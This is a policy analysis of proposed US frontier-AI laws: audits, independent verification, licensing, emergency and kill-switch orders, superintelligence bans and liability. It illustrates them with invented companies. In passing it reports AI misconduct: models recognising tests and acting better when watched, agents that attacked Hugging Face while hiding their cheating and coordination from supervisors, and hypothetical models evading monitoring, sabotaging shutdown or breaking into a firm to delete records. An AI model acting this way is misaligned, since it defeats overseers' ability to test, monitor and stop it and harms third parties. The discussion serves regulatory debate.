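| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |

Suppose Corvane's plan promises to give each new model a written exam on dangerous pathogens and to release the model if it scores below 90%. A new model scores 85%, and Corvane releases it. The auditor finds that the company kept its promise. The IVO may object that a written exam shows very little about whether the model could guide an amateur through laboratory work, and that the 90% threshold is arbitrary. The auditor's finding and the IVO's objection would both be correct. If the plan were excellent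 but Corvane skipped the exam to meet a launch date, the IVO might praise the plan while the auditor reported the breach.

If audits only checked whether developers followed their own plans, developers would have a reason to write vague ones, since a promise such as "we will take appropriate measures" is hard to break. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements limit this somewhat, but they apply to every large developer and will probably stay general. The IVO's role is to identify when a company's plan is too weak for its models. It must also file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model is more capable than expected.

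The consequences of a bad assessment are much less clear. Corvane has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO says it isn't, Corvane must send that opinion to the Under Secretary. But section 5 sets no fine for inadequate safeguards or for failing to make the corrections. The Under Secretary's rules may specify when corrective action is mandatory, though the bill's list of punishable violations doesn't mention those rules. The IVO must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary only if it sees an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order.

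A company could therefore fail assessment after assessment and lawfully carry on, as long as it replied to correspondence. Bad publicity would put some pressure on it, as would customers and insurers who read the published reports. Still, Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, has asked Congress to give the government ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This modest change would make the Act more effective than higher fines for late paperwork would. It would be enough to require companies to make the IVO's corrections or persuade the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

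### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The IVO judges a developer's safeguards against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and the size of each. In the simplest case, with one possible catastrophe, the safeguards are adequate if

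B > p × L

where B is the anticipated benefit, p the probability of the catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and L the loss if it happens.

Suppose that Corvane's new model is expected to bring benefits worth $40 billion, and that the main danger is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than US agencies use in cost-benefit studies, the loss would be $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the pandemic is below 0.4%, because 0.4% of $10 trillion is $40 billion. An IVO that estimates the probability at 0.1% will calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one that estimates it at 1% will calculate $100 billion and reject them.

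No test can show which of these two IVOs is right. An assessor might break the probability into steps: a 50% chance that a capable group attempts an attack, a 20% chance that it gets past the model's safeguards, a 10% chance that the model's help makes the difference, and a 10% chance that the resulting pathogen kills a million people. Multiplied together, these give 0.1%. If each of the four guesses is too low by a factor of 1.8, which is well within the range of honest disagreement, the true figure is about 1%, which reverses the verdict. The track record can't settle the matter either, because it would take about 750 comparable models without a catastrophe to be 95% confident from the record alone that the probability was below 0.4% per model.

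Regulators also weigh benefits against risks for medicines, and a rule that tolerated no risk would forbid every frontier model. But a drug company gives the regulator data on side effects from a trial with thousands of patients, whereas the IVO would have to rely almost entirely on judgement. In practice, it would probably avoid weighing benefits against risks and ask whether Corvane's precautions matched those of other careful developers. That is a sensible question, but it makes industry custom the standard, and the Act was supposed to provide a check on that custom.

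The standard compares the model's whole benefit with its whole risk, a flaw that better measurement wouldn't fix. If everyone agreed that the probability was 0.3%, the model would pass. A further $100 million safeguard that cut the probability to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $20 billion, yet the standard wouldn't require it. The standard also allows more danger the more useful a model is. With benefits of $400 billion, Corvane could run a 4% risk of killing a million people, most of whom might never have used the model. Congress could fix much of this by also requiring any safeguard that reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Assessors would still be guessing at probabilities, but many cheap precautions would be required whichever guess they used.

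### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Corvane would choose its own auditor and its own IVO. An auditor and a developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The bill leaves most such rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to disclose their funding and may license one only after finding it independent of the AI industry. Neither section stops Corvane from replacing a strict assessor with a more lenient one the next year. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative preparing his own AI bill, said legislators there were trying to solve the same problem.

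Credit-rating agencies show how badly this arrangement can fail. Moody's and its competitors earn most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. The agencies also had poor models of the housing market, so their fees don't fully explain the failure. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign raters to new securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

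Financial auditing had its own scandal when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In one year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years and set up a board to inspect auditing firms. American companies still choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act has no inspection board, but the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which could serve a similar purpose if used often. Section 7 would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry.

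The best evidence on changing who chooses the auditor comes from an experiment on industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where such plants already had to hire environmental auditors. The researchers picked 233 of the plants at random, randomly assigned auditors to them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the second year, the researchers also paid the assigned auditors more for accurate readings.

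Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the changes were largely introduced together, the experiment can't show how much assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements.

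Trahan's revision would have the government assign evaluators, so Corvane could no longer shop for a lenient one and evaluators would have less to fear from giving bad news. The benefit might be smaller than in Gujarat, because an engineer can measure a chimney's soot again, while two competent IVOs may disagree about the risk of a pandemic that hasn't happened. There will also be few IVOs to choose from, at least for some years. Assignment should help most with the parts of an assessment that someone else can check, such as whether Corvane ran the tests it reported and whether a second team gets the same scores.

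The revision would also guarantee evaluators access. Under the July text, an IVO gets "timely access upon request" to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and it must describe any serious limits on that access in its report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version describes access "at any time", which goes further than the bill. Corvane can impose security rules on its assessors, and may ban the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. Some restrictions are necessary, since an assessor's laptop could be an easy way to steal a model. But an assessor who sees everything a week after a release can no longer influence it, so the timing of access in the final text will matter as much as the scope.

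The July bill holds IVOs to account mainly through the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short of the standard. The IVO keeps its licence if it shows that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer ignored it. This gives an IVO good reason to report problems, but also to attach a long list of recommendations to every report in case one of them proves relevant. Section 5 sets no fine for an IVO that misleads the government. People injured in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

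The threat is also weaker if there are few IVOs. After Arthur Andersen's collapse, four large firms audited nearly every big American company. In 2005 prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against one of them, KPMG, instead of indicting it, partly because they worried about losing another large audit firm. An Under Secretary with only two licensed IVOs would face the same difficulty.

### Whether the tests and the testers exist

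The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), published a month before the bill, examined an earlier proposal for a federal framework. It concluded that the most important requirements depended on things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks and a body of certified assessors. It also found no established metrics for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and an audit under Trahan's revision would need them. The institute expected all this to take several years to build, while the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules.

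Under those rules, the Under Secretary can license an IVO only after finding that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. That standard is so demanding that an honest official might be unable to say any applicant meets it. In that case Corvane would never have to hire an IVO, because its one-year deadline starts only when the first licensed IVO is ready to take on work. More likely, the Under Secretary will approve early applicants leniently so that the system can start. The annual compliance audit doesn't depend on a licence, so it could begin on time.

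The new office may also be short of staff. People qualified to read incident reports and judge applications from IVOs could earn far more at the companies they would oversee. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The July bill has neither provision. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration.

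Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the panel Keith covered that legislators must first define what an AI audit measures. He suggested borrowing from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That would work well for checking how companies protect model weights, since auditors already check companies against security standards. It would also suit compliance audits, which compare a company's conduct with a written document. Standards bodies have much less to offer on testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the researchers who design those tests still disagree about them.

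The tests may also become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to tell which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models in the study are now well over a year old, and there is no reason to think their successors are worse at recognising tests.

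There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warned that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

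Testing is still useful, because a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. Good results are harder to interpret, since the model may be safe or may have behaved well only because it detected the test, and an IVO's approval would rest on good results. Assessors can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary work, examining what happens inside the model as well as what it writes, and comparing the tests with records of real use. Corvane's staff would be using a new model for months before its release, and section 5 entitles the IVO to the logs.

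## Licensing, orders to stop, and bans

A developer can usually keep working while people argue about the findings of an audit or assessment, so stopping it takes a different kind of power. Legislators have proposed licences, emergency orders and bans. A developer that needs a licence may not proceed until the government approves, one subject to emergency orders may proceed until the government stops it, and one subject to a ban may not proceed at all. Tam reported in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, in late November 2026, that the federal proposals to suspend or shut down dangerous models had yet to become law.

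| | Licence | Emergency order | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The developer waits | The developer continues | The developer breaks the law if it proceeds |
| Who must produce evidence | The developer, in advance | The government, quickly | A prosecutor, usually afterwards |
| Most likely mistake | Holding back a safe model | Acting too late | Forbidding too much, or leaving people unsure what the law forbids |

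Officials are often slow, short of staff or divided, so it matters a lot what happens when they do nothing. If they are unsure whether a model is safe, it stays on hold when it needs a licence but goes ahead when they have only an emergency power to stop it.

### Approval before training or release

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Licensed companies would have had to manage their risks, test models before release, govern their data and report harmful incidents, and the body could have audited applicants. The licence would have covered a company's conduct more than any particular model.

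The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review some models before deployment. Mitt Romney introduced it with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent, two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill expired. The office would have reviewed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It was to oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, so a model's tendency to escape control would have mattered only if it led to one of them. The bill also defined deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used an unreviewed model for its own research.

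A licensing office would need to know where the large computers are in order to find developers before they finish training. S. 5616 defined a covered data centre as one that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a site would take just under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of its maximum. A company hoping to train a frontier model in a few weeks needs a site of roughly this size or larger, and such a site is hard to hide from an electricity supplier.

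Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another proposal in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing is weaker than licensing if the government must allow the release whatever the result, though the company would at least know about a bad result.

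Approval before training has to work differently from approval before release because there is no model to test yet. Officials could examine how much computation the developer plans to use, how it will protect the weights, when it will pause to test the unfinished model, and which results would make it stop. Similarly, under American drug law, a company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Approval before release resembles the later step, when the company submits its trial results and may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application.

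The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also has to approve aircraft. It certifies each new design, which it says can take five to nine years, and then certifies each aircraft. Passengers and patients can't test the safety of aircraft and drugs themselves, so the law makes manufacturers prove it to a regulator that can judge the evidence. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, though many of the people they put at risk aren't customers.

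The comparison is weaker on what the manufacturer has to prove. A drug company tests its product against a named disease and counts the patients who recover, and the FAA's standards draw on decades of crash investigations. There is no agreed limit on the acceptable risk that an AI model will help with a weapon or escape control. A licensing office would have to invent one, and would have the same trouble with guessed probabilities as the IVOs, the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act.

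### Delay, incumbents and expertise

A ten-month review would be very long for a product that developers replace several times a year. Developers also change their models after release. An office that reviewed every change would always have a backlog, but if it approved changes with little scrutiny, it could miss an important one. For example, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. It paid too little attention to new software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

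To limit delay, the office could follow the FDA's 30-day rule for human trials and let a developer go ahead unless it objects by a deadline. It could also review a model while the company does its own testing, which would add little time. But approval by default would remove part of licensing's appeal, since an overworked office would let models through by missing its deadlines.

Licensing might also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that regulation could become a "moat" around the leading AI companies. He has some reason for suspicion, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain scale.

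If a licence application cost $30 million in tests, staff and legal fees, it would take 0.15% of the roughly $20 billion a year that Corvane, the invented conglomerate from earlier sections, spends on AI. It would take more than 6% of the roughly $470 million a year that Larkspur, the invented start-up, spends. Waiting would cost Larkspur even more. During a six-month review it would spend over $230 million before it could sell the new model, and it has taken in only $30 million in three years. Corvane would have other products to sell in the meantime.

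Incumbents may also shape the standards, since officials without experience in the field will treat what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do as good practice. Some conditions could exclude a whole way of doing business. For example, requiring every licensed developer to be able to withdraw its model would forbid open-weight releases, which are one of the main sources of competition for companies that keep their weights secret.

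Supporters of regulation reply that it can exempt small companies. Rep. Obernolte's office made this argument for the FRONTIER Act, stating that because coverage depends on large investments in AI research, smaller innovators can spend their time building technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". S. 5616 only declared that new requirements should not bar new entrants. A threshold protects start-ups while they are small, but the ones most likely to challenge Google are those about to cross it.

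A better reply is that the barrier to entry is already high. A company that has to raise a billion dollars to compete will rarely fail because it needs another $30 million. Congress could also reduce the extra cost by having the government run the required tests for free and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Delay is harder to fix and hurts newcomers more, so the length of the review would probably determine how anticompetitive a licence was.

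The government's lack of expertise is a problem for every form of regulation, but most of all for licensing, because officials would have to judge every covered model, including the harmless ones. S. 5616 would have let its proposed office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and dismissal, and required eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, to each lend it at least one employee for a year. That might be enough to review a few models a year. Officials who fell behind would be tempted to rely on the applicants, as the FAA did when it delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

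Licensing is easier to justify for a step that nobody can undo. An emergency order may be enough to correct a mistaken release if the company hosts the model itself and can switch it off, but a company can't recall weights it has published. Requiring a licence only to publish the weights of the most capable models, or to let a model direct the training of its successor, would involve far fewer reviews than requiring one for every release.

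### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House text defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

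Suppose Corvane's IVO is examining a model the company uses only in-house. The IVO finds that the model can break into power grid control systems and has twice got past the company's monitoring. The table shows how the July 2026 text applies to this case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2029, 9 a.m. | The IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk; it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours |
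| 4 June, 9 a.m. | The IVO's deadline; it sends the referral |
| 6 June | The Secretary serves a provisional order without warning, and Corvane must comply at once |
| 9 June | Deadline for sending the order to four committees of Congress |
| 16 June | Corvane applies for a hearing on the last day allowed |
| 16 July | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 20 July | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
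| 18 October | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 16 January 2030 | A full 90-day renewal lapses |

Normally the Secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it, but must explain why in writing and offer the developer that chance promptly afterwards. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. Corvane could shorten this period by asking for a hearing on the first day. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 30, and the order would lapse within seven days of the decision unless a final order had replaced it.

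A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts. Corvane can apply to end the order early, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. These rules make it hard to leave an order in force through neglect, which is a danger with emergency powers.

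Corvane has much less protection during the first weeks. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. No court may review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. In this example, the model would be idle for 44 days before a judge could look at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would then hear the case quickly, but it would consider only whether the order was lawful and reasonable. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

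An order can cover only particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. Corvane might, for example, keep using the model to find flaws in its own software but lose the ability to run it on the open internet. The order also covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and any later model whose training relied substantially on the original's outputs, so Corvane couldn't escape it by training a copy under a new name. A cloud company that knew about the order would also be barred from helping Corvane defy it.

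Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A single 45-day violation could cost Corvane up to $450 million, or about eight days of its AI spending. A determined company might pay that to keep a decisive lead, so the criminal penalties matter more. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General can also get an injunction without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

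### Where an emergency order could fail

The timetable starts when someone notices the danger, which may be too late. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company established only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents had tried to hide their cheating and coordination while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. An order on 20 July might have prevented another attack, but it would have come a week after this one ended.

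The high threshold adds to the problem. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that no incident recently disclosed by the leading labs had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Secretary could act before such harm occurred, but would have to find that it was impending, and convincing evidence may not exist until the harm begins. The FAA, for example, did not ground the 737 MAX until 13 March 2019, after the second crash and after China and the European Union had grounded it.

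No order can contain a model once its weights are published. If Corvane posted the weights and thousands of people downloaded them, the Secretary could make Corvane take down its own copy. The order would not bind people who had acted independently of Corvane, and most of them would be impossible to find. Officials therefore need to act before publication, yet the Act lets a developer publish its report on a new model at the moment of release. They might learn of the danger on the same day they lose the ability to contain it. Requiring 30 days' notice before a developer publishes a frontier model's weights would give officials time to examine the model and issue an order, without the delay of a full licence.

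Even with good evidence, the Commerce Secretary may not want to act. The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and a president who wants to keep a lead over China, or who is friendly with a company's owner, can discourage action. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but may ignore the advice. An administration that dislikes a company could also halt that company's model for 45 days before a judge can intervene.

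The Act guards against the misuse of orders better than against a refusal to issue one. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days and a report on the use of the power twice a year. That report must cover orders, hearings and court cases, but it need not cover IVO referrals that the Secretary rejected. If the Secretary ignored the warning about Corvane's model, Congress might never hear of it. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week, with a copy to the same committees, would take little work and make a politically motivated refusal much riskier.

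Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other order based substantially on such a risk. This would discourage improvised measures like the June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models. But an administration could probably still use export law by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

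Anthropic's draft bill deals with political pressure by involving a judge from the start. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Anthropic has an interest in making such orders harder to get, but American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, so the delay need not be long. The bill's process would not help if the Commerce Secretary refused to seek an order.

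### Corrective orders and the kill switch

The July text gives the government very few powers to act when an assessment is unfavourable but no catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, which require a company to fix a particular weakness, for example by improving the security around its weights, while it continues to operate. She has not yet published the full text, so it is unclear what evidence officials would need to issue an order or what the penalty for disobeying one would be.

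Banking law shows one way to write such a power. Since 1991, American regulators have had to take increasingly strict measures as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, starting with requiring a plan to rebuild it and ending with closure. Congress adopted this system after regulators let failing savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, at great cost to taxpayers. A law on AI developers could likewise require regulators to issue a corrective order after, say, two assessments in a row found the same serious weakness. Officials would keep more discretion than bank regulators have, because AI has no single measure comparable to bank capital, but the requirement would still make it harder for them to do nothing.

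Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants graduated powers for emergencies too. He argues that the government now has no options between inaction and a drastic shutdown, and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

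The bill would first require developers to maintain the technical ability to obey orders to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. The FRONTIER Act's required safety plans do not cover this ability. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one capability, and the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. A hospital network that depended on the model, for example, might need to switch to an earlier version before the shutdown.

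| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Harm involved | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; no minimum for sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from monitoring or loss of control |
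| Developers covered | Any frontier developer | Those earning at least $500 million a year from the technology |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None stated |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The two bills would apply in different cases. If a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down but hurt nobody, Homeland Security could act at once, while the Commerce Secretary would first have to find that a catastrophe was impending. If an assessor discovered that a model could probably cause a pandemic but nothing had happened yet, only Commerce could act. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties, so it would not reach a model that a developer used only internally.

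The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a test without triggering an order. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, while the company could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. Congress could settle this in a sentence by limiting the exception to behaviour that affects nobody outside the test.

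The bill gives developers quicker access to a court but weaker protection otherwise. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second order. But the order has no expiry date, so the Secretary would never have to justify it again with new evidence. A combined law could take the shutdown capability and lower triggers from Lieu's bill and the expiry dates from section 8.

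### Banning superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The act would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause advanced AI development and direct the government to seek international agreements to the same end, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

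In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Crowell & Moring listed narrower abilities among the bill's criteria.

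As the summary words it, the ban would cover systems that "match" people. Most researchers call such systems AGI and use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. The ban would therefore forbid what several frontier developers say they are trying to build. A prosecutor might even argue that it covers some models already on sale, since they do as well as people on many different tasks.

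The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Developers of AI below the level of superintelligence would then work under something close to licensing. The summary sets no date for this, and new agencies can take a long time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later, but senators who objected to its structure delayed the confirmation of its first director until July 2013. A president could also end the AI pause early by approving weak rules, or extend it by appointing nobody to the agency.

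A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

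The best argument for a ban is that the other instruments depend on people being able to correct mistakes. An emergency order works only if the model can't prevent people from carrying it out, and a licence works only if testers can recognise a dangerous model. A system much more capable than its makers might defeat both, and nobody has shown how to control one. If the first failure could be permanent, it makes sense to forbid building such a system until someone can show that it is safe. The pause also has a more practical merit, because companies normally gain when a regulator is slow to write its rules, but the pause would give them a strong reason to want the agency staffed and working.

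Critics who accept that the danger is real can still object that the law doesn't tell a developer where to stop. Capabilities often appear unplanned during training, so a company might not know it had broken the law until it tested the finished model. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and "a broad range of domains or tasks" gives very little notice to someone facing 20 years in prison. Such a definition could also forbid models that would speed up medical research, and nobody could count precisely how many lives would be lost as a result. The ban would also bind only the United States unless other countries agreed to one, which again raises the problem of the race with China.

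The uncertain definition is easier to fix than the lack of international agreement. Congress could have the agency publish specific tests for prohibited abilities and require approval for any training run above a stated amount of computation. A developer would then face prison only for skipping the approval or exceeding its terms. That would make the ban more like a licence that the agency must refuse in certain cases. The change would weaken the sponsors' message but make the ban much easier for prosecutors to enforce.

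Other proposals would ban a method of development. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement as well as superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards were in place. Officials could watch for a method before it produced anything dangerous, for instance by checking who approves each experiment. But developers already use AI to write code and run tests, so lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

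### Who should hold the power

Most of the recent bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. It already houses CAISI, which tests frontier models, and the bureau that controls chip exports, so a new office there could start sooner than a new agency. But the department also exists to promote American business, which conflicts with regulating it. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974. The FRONTIER Act makes the problem worse by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary. S. 5616 would have had the president choose a national security expert and the Senate confirm the choice, which would at least have let senators question the candidate.

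An independent agency, like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, would normally have several commissioners with fixed terms whom the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court has weakened that protection. In 2020 it struck down the protection for an agency with a single director, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals. Congress can still give an agency its own budget and require it to publish its findings, and these measures may now protect its judgement better than fixed terms do. Sanders and Casar's cabinet-level agency would have a high profile but little independence, since cabinet members answer to the president.

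Homeland Security would exercise its powers under the Kill Switch Act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA is useful during an attack because it knows how attackers break into power grids and hospitals and works with the people who run them. But it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has little experience of biological weapons or of how developers train models. The Energy Department, which Blumenthal and Hawley chose in 2025, has national laboratories with powerful computers and scientists cleared to work on weapons secrets, but it has never regulated the software industry.

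Different parts of the government could test models and order them stopped. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories could run the tests, and a Senate-confirmed official outside the Commerce Secretary's control could decide whether to stop a model, with a judge reviewing each order within days. Because that official's job wouldn't include promoting the industry, it would be easier for them to act on a bad test result. The scientists' written findings would also make such a result harder to ignore.

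## Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Licences and emergency orders require an official to judge a model before it does harm. Liability law leaves that judgement to the developer, which may release any model it chooses but must compensate anyone the model harms. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its own models better than a regulator does. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's fines, damages go to the victim and grow with the harm.

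Senator Hawley made this argument at a hearing on 30 September 2026. He predicted that AI companies would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also objected to companies helping to write their own regulations. Liability gives companies less opportunity to shape the rules, because judges and juries apply a general standard to each case.

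### What a claimant must prove

Suppose Corvane, the invented retail and cloud computing group, is testing an agent on a hard task. The agent finds an exposed password, breaks into Marlpit, an invented payroll company, and deletes some of its records. Marlpit loses $4 million. It has no contract with Corvane, so to recover the money it would mainly rely on tort law, which is mostly state law and covers harm that people and companies cause one another.

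| Type of claim | What Marlpit must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Corvane owed it a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable developer would, which caused the loss | Identifying the missing precaution; courts often reject claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Corvane supplied a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, which caused the loss | Corvane was still testing the agent and had not supplied it to anyone |
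| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Corvane's activity was abnormally dangerous, and the loss came from that danger | Persuading a court that testing an agent is like blasting rock |

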